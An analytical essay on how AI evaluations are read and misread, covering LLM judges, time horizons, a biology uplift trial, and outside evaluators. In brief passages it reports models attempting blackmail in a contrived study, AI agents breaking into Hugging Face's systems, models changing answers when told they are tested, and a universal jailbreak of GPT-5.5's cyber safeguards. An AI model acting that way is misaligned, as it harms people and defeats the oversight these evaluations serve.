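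Epstein replayed 378 player actions from nine games of a crisis exercise using the original die rolls, so any change in an outcome came from the ruling. In one case, the player had claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and rolled a 10. The exercise's rulebook required a 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, required a 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

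He also ran two judges again on the same actions. When they started from the rulebook's number and could adjust it, Claude Opus 5 changed 2.9 per cent of the outcomes on a second run and Gemini changed 6.1 per cent. When they set the number themselves, Claude changed 15.9 per cent and Gemini 13.5 per cent. Switching from one model to the other then changed 17.5 per cent of the outcomes, hardly more than running the same judge twice.

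An overall score can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. The panel must have turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures.

Epstein therefore recommends counting how many rulings each conclusion depends on. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed whenever he reran a judge. Another depended on 190, and only one rerun changed it, in one of nine games. He also wants evaluators to publish the judge's exact settings, how far it could depart from the rubric and how often it rules differently on the same case.

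The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show which rulings were right. It also used a single scenario, and Epstein acknowledges that he hasn't yet shown that judges behave the same way when grading AI work. Earlier research he reviews gives other reasons for caution. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, but later studies found that AI judges tend to favour their own writing and may change their verdict when the order of the answers changes.

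### Better than which humans?

METR timed people on its tasks for comparison, but most of them were contractors who had never seen the code before. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same ratio applied to a 16-hour task, a maintainer would finish it in roughly one to three hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon is therefore closer to replacing two days of a newcomer's work than two days of a maintainer's.

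The timings are also rough. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task, but including them would make the tasks look longer.

ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level of a game was the median number of actions among the players who completed it. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that this was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim is limited to performance on the benchmark.

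"Human level" can also mean different things on the same test. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public ones. These figures are compatible because the first measures whether people can solve each game, and the second measures how efficiently the average tester did so. A model that scored 60 per cent would beat the average tester but still fall short of what people can do.

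### From the test to the job

Benchmarks are often named for broader abilities than their tasks can measure. One check is whether a benchmark's scores agree with other signs of the same ability. METR cites SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, on which OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Higher-paid jobs should take longer and so should have been harder for the models. METR's note leaves the result unexplained.

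METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and results a computer can score. Among tasks of the same length, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" ones, such as those in a changing environment. In later work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring, since code can pass every test and still not be good enough for a maintainer to accept.

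The horizon also varies widely between kinds of work. METR found it to be 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. ARC Prize is similarly cautious about its own test, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals. It does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

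Suppose the ministry wants a model to write software that sends targets over telephone lines when the relay fails. The press office might write, "The model can do two days of our engineers' work on its own." A defensible version would be:

> In METR's tests, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take skilled newcomers roughly 16 hours, and it may do better. Nobody has tested it on our network or checked whether our engineers would accept its code.

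To close the gap, the ministry could give the model ten past repairs from its own system, have engineers review the results without knowing who wrote them, and record how long they spend correcting each one.

### Real progress on flawed tests

A benchmark with faulty tasks can still reveal large gains. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Under the assumptions least favourable to progress, that every early pass came from the 482 sound tasks and that the later model passed all 249 broken ones, the success rate on sound tasks would still have doubled, from 35 to 70 per cent. The broken tasks alone therefore can't explain the rise, though copied or remembered solutions could account for part of it, and the audit may have missed some faults.

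Time horizons are also better evidence about the trend than about any single model. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If every measurement were ten times too high, models would reach a given horizon about 3.3 doublings, or 23 months, later than measured. At the 89-day doubling time that METR calculated for models since 2024, the delay would be only about ten months. The trend itself is uncertain, because changing the task collection shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR later corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, but measured growth is still rapid after both changes.

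The same five checks apply to low scores. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, Sol 7.8 and Astra 62.7, all in 2026. Anyone who treated the first score as a lasting limit of language models was proved wrong within months. ARC Prize, which designed the test, made a milder version of this mistake. It had expected that even a model that solved the games would need many more actions than a person, and that this would continue to separate humans from AI, but Astra needed about half as many actions as a person.

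## Reading a pass or a null result as permission to release

Developers want a model to score high on useful tasks and low on dangerous ones, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A low score on a dangerous task can become the main reason for releasing the model.

The island ministry has the same problem with its AI targeting tool, which must never propose firing on a ferry. After a test in which it never did, officials could make four different claims:

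| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The tool cannot propose firing on a ferry | A reason why no picture could make it do so, such as a separate lock that removes ferries from the target list |
| We did not see it propose firing on a ferry | A complete record of the test |
| We found no significant difference between crews with the tool and crews without it | A fair comparison, and a calculation of how large a difference it could have missed |
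| The risk to ferries is acceptable | Estimates of the danger and the benefit, and someone with the authority to accept the risk |

All four sound like "the tool is safe", so an official can easily observe the second or third and announce the first or fourth.

Suppose 60 of the test pictures showed ferries. A tool that wrongly targets one ferry in 20 would still make no mistakes on all 60 about 5 per cent of the time (0.95^60 = 0.046). If crews photograph 1,000 ferries a month, that tool would propose firing on about 50 of them. A test of this size without mistakes is therefore weak evidence against an error rate that no ministry would accept, even if the ferries at sea look just like those in the archive.

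### What a failed attempt shows

If a model completes a dangerous task honestly and repeatedly, it can do it. If it fails, testers know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time they gave it. Suppose they try several methods, and the model succeeds in shares s₁, s₂ and so on of its attempts. Leaving luck aside, its capability C is at least as high as the best result:

C ≥ max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

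Trying another test method can raise a model's best score, as two new harness settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but can't lower it, so a low score is only a lower bound on capability. Luck can make that bound too high, because the best of 20 noisy scores is probably a lucky one. Testers can correct for this by repeating the best-scoring method on new tasks.

The person using the model matters too. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports results from a 322-question test on solving problems in virology. Leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, novices with AI help scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. The novices used older models, which may explain some of the gap, but it still suggests that people often get much less out of a model than it can deliver.

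Testers who want to claim that a model can't help an attacker therefore have to try at least as hard as an attacker would. One way is to remove the model's safeguards first. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cyber tests deliberately lower safeguards to measure underlying capability, and that such tests don't show how the public version ordinarily behaves. Tests with the safeguards in place can miss that capability, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. If so, its pass is valid only until someone gets around the refusal.

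### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that used harmless materials and together resemble the work of making a virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety filters, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

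The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), and so did five people without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would succeed, and their sample would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With only five successes in the internet group, the AI group needed 13, or 17 per cent, for the difference to be statistically significant. Twelve successes, more than twice the internet group's total, would have been reported as "no significant difference".

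If the true success rate had been 17 per cent, bad luck would also often have produced fewer than 13 successes. With two groups of about 76, the trial would have detected an improvement four times out of five only if AI help had raised the rate from 6.6 to at least roughly 22 per cent. By Hong and colleagues' own calculation, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a rise to about 12 per cent.

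After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the chance of some benefit is about 85 per cent. The interval for the main outcome happens to end at the same number, but this one describes single tasks and depends on the model's assumptions. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 21 results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late stage has usually passed the earlier ones.

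### What the trial rules out and what it leaves open

The result is far more informative about large effects. If the 77 people were a fair sample, the success rate for such novices with those models was probably between 2 and 13 per cent. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent. At that rate, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. A researcher on the trial, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result led several people, reasonably, to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once people had seen the result and each other's forecasts.

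The trial does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. It also included no experts, who might gain more from AI than beginners do, and no one with long practice in using the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, for instance, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. People who used the models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to analyse, so more use alone might not have helped. Nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, any of which could stop a real attacker.

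Newer models may also give better help. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for one task. Only 12 of them completed it, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks show that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their final attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been 41 per cent instead of 21. Many of the others had received wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious mistakes.

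The 41 per cent figure may be too high for the whole group, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Better advice from a model also doesn't prove that a novice could carry it out. But after this reanalysis, the 2025 trial is no longer evidence that a lack of manual skill will keep novices from succeeding with better models.

Hindustan Times correctly reported that four people with AI and five without it had finished, and that the models gave "no significant uplift". But many readers will have taken "significant" to mean "important", and concluded that any benefit was too small to matter. The website Quantum Zeitgeist gave the opposite impression by putting the AI group's 69 per cent success rate on one task in its headline without the internet group's 55 per cent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's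 own summary, is more careful. It limits the null result to the "most demanding measure" and mentions the positive trend.

The paper itself is less careful in places. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to AI "did not improve" completion of the core tasks, though they immediately add that the small number of successes limits what anyone can learn. "We could not detect an improvement" would have been safer. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, whose authors include Coleman Breen and Bryce Cai, reports that access to AI substantially improved novices' results on biology problems they could solve at a computer. The two studies are compatible because answering a question and doing the work are different tasks.

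### One sentence about a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, studied a simpler effect by telling models that they were being tested. He asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He set each of five facts about the war, including the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, to low or high, which gave 32 scenarios. Every model judged each scenario ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 judgments.

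With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3. It fell for all 20 models, though by very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped by about five points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 27 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect for 17 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to the probability of success and to support at home. Chupilkin found no clear increase in the weight of civilian deaths overall.

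This is good evidence that a test's wording can change its result, but it isn't evidence of deception. Showing deception would require reason to think that a model was trying to create a false belief about how it would behave. The sentence openly stated what the test was about, and the models may have taken "human values" as an instruction to apply those values, much as a student writes differently after learning that an essay will be marked for style. Chupilkin also says that his results don't establish deception.

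He could separate these explanations by adding two more versions. One would mention only the test ("You are being tested"), and the other would mention only values ("Consider human values"). If only the second lowered the scores, the models would be responding to the values rather than to the test.

The experiment also can't show how often models recognise a test that nobody has announced. The version without the sentence doesn't show how a model would act as a real adviser either, because it is still an artificial question that demands a single number. Even so, if a model passes a safety test whose instructions mention safety, the developer should run the test again without that mention before anyone relies on the pass.

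Researchers can misread alarming results just as easily. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes complaints by the UK AI Security Institute that many tests for secret misbehaviour lack control conditions and that people often exaggerate their results. In one famous case, Anthropic's researchers got models to attempt blackmail by removing nearly all their other options. This showed that the models could attempt blackmail in those circumstances, but most of the coverage didn't mention how hard the researchers had worked to produce that behaviour.

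### "Not reached" and "cannot rule out"

AI developers promise stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. After testing, a developer may announce that a model hasn't reached a threshold, or that the developer can't rule out that it has. Both statements can describe the same data, though the first sounds reassuring and the second alarming.

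Suppose a developer had set its threshold at doubling a novice's chance of completing the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial. It could truthfully report either that it had found no evidence of a doubling, since the AI group did slightly worse, or that it couldn't rule one out, since the interval extends to 2.62. The choice matters because a company that writes "not reached" will usually carry on as before, while one that writes "cannot rule out" has given itself a reason to add safeguards.

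In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Earlier models had done worse than experts on biology tests, and companies could use those low scores as part of the case that the risk was small. Once models began to beat the experts, companies could no longer make that argument. But the high scores didn't show that a novice could make a weapon, and the companies rightly didn't claim that they did.

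A finding of low risk needs its own support, as Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 illustrates. METR (2026) judged that the section on the danger that AI might speed up the development of more powerful AI did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the claims covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so nobody could use them to clear the more capable Mythos Preview. METR's criticism doesn't show that the risk was high. The section's conclusion may still be correct, but a poor argument gives readers no good reason to accept it.

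Once a developer says it can't rule out a dangerous ability, the case for release depends on its safeguards, and those need testing too. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's cyber safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

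Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word, which is nearly right, though the company also cited tests by outsiders it had hired. A fair statement would have been, "The institute broke an earlier version of the safeguards in six hours. OpenAI reports that the final version withstood attacks by its own testers, but the institute could not check it."

### The developer as sponsor, designer and audience

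A military sponsor can bias a game even when other people design and analyse it. An AI developer often commissions the test, designs it, supplies the model, interprets the score and decides whether the score is good enough to release the product, and it gains from the release. This does not make a result false, but there may be nobody at any stage who has a reason to look for errors in the developer's favour.

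Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy, and OpenAI has used several. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to judge what is relevant. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside tests help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. This is true provided the evaluators can examine what the company may have overlooked and publish what they find.

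In September 2026, after agents run by OpenAI had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, pledged to let evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Altman promised them "employee-like access". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

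The agreements that followed differ considerably. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's terms at Anthropic, announced on 15 October. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms Apollo Research accepted at OpenAI a month later.

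| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
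| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects readers better than silence would, though they still won't learn what the employee said.

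Critics doubt that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answers that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so the programme does cover important work.

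Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams as well. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but anyone can check the terms the article quotes. The article also reports that the earlier investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'.

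Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, and that two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute could make other employees cautious either way.

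Evaluators also have a conflict of interest when the company they evaluate pays them. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report shows that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome conclusion about a company it works with, but one example can't show how often evaluators soften their conclusions to keep their access.

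Hong and colleagues' trial also had links to the industry through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that helped fund it. The Forum and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main outcome before the participants started, which matters more than this assurance because it prevented anyone from choosing a more convenient outcome after seeing the data.

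### What an audit law could change

The companies' pledges are voluntary, and so is the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the document signalled no government regulation for now. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. An AI company currently chooses its evaluator and sets the evaluator's terms, which a bank can't do with its examiner.

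An audit law could take those choices away from the developer. It could have a public body appoint the evaluators and pay them through a levy on the industry, and it could give the evaluators a right of access to the developer's records and staff. It could also require the developer to reply publicly to every serious finding and to hold back the model until someone had tested the final safeguards. That last requirement would have closed the gap in the testing of GPT-5.5.

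Legal independence wouldn't make the tests any better, though. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the test settings. A law that only required every model to pass an audit might encourage people to read a pass as proof of safety. A better law would require auditors to state what they tested, what they couldn't test and how large a danger they could have missed.

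### Some rule is necessary

Developers can fairly reply that they have to decide without proof, because no test can show that a model will never help anyone do harm. A company that waited for proof would never release a model, and people would lose benefits such as better medicine and better defences against attack.

Nobody could run a large enough trial before every release. Suppose AI gives novices no help, and their success rate is 6.6 per cent with or without it. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that AI doesn't double that rate, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Even their smaller trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running.

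In a piece for METR, a researcher who worked on one trial suggests a compromise in which developers would test each model with quicker methods and support larger trials about twice a year to check whether those methods work. If a trial showed more danger than expected, developers would tighten their safeguards. They would have to develop the tighter safeguards in advance, since good ones take months to build.

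That rule is sensible for a model the company runs on its own computers, as long as misuse in the meantime is unlikely and wouldn't be catastrophic. It doesn't work for a model whose weights, the numbers that make it run, anyone can download, because the company can't recall the copies. A company needs much stronger evidence that it hasn't missed a problem before that kind of release.

A developer can make its rule open to criticism by publishing it before the test. For the novice trial, it might have written:

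> We will treat the model as dangerous if the data are compatible with a doubling of novices' success. In that case we will keep the strictest safeguards until the results of a larger trial are in, and we will not publish the weights. An outside team will test the final safeguards before release.

Under this rule, the null result would have led to more safeguards, because the interval reached 2.62, above the threshold of two. Critics could argue that the rule is too cautious and the threshold should be three, or that it is too lax because the trial left out experts. Either way, the company would still have to say who accepted the remaining risk on behalf of people who will never use the model.
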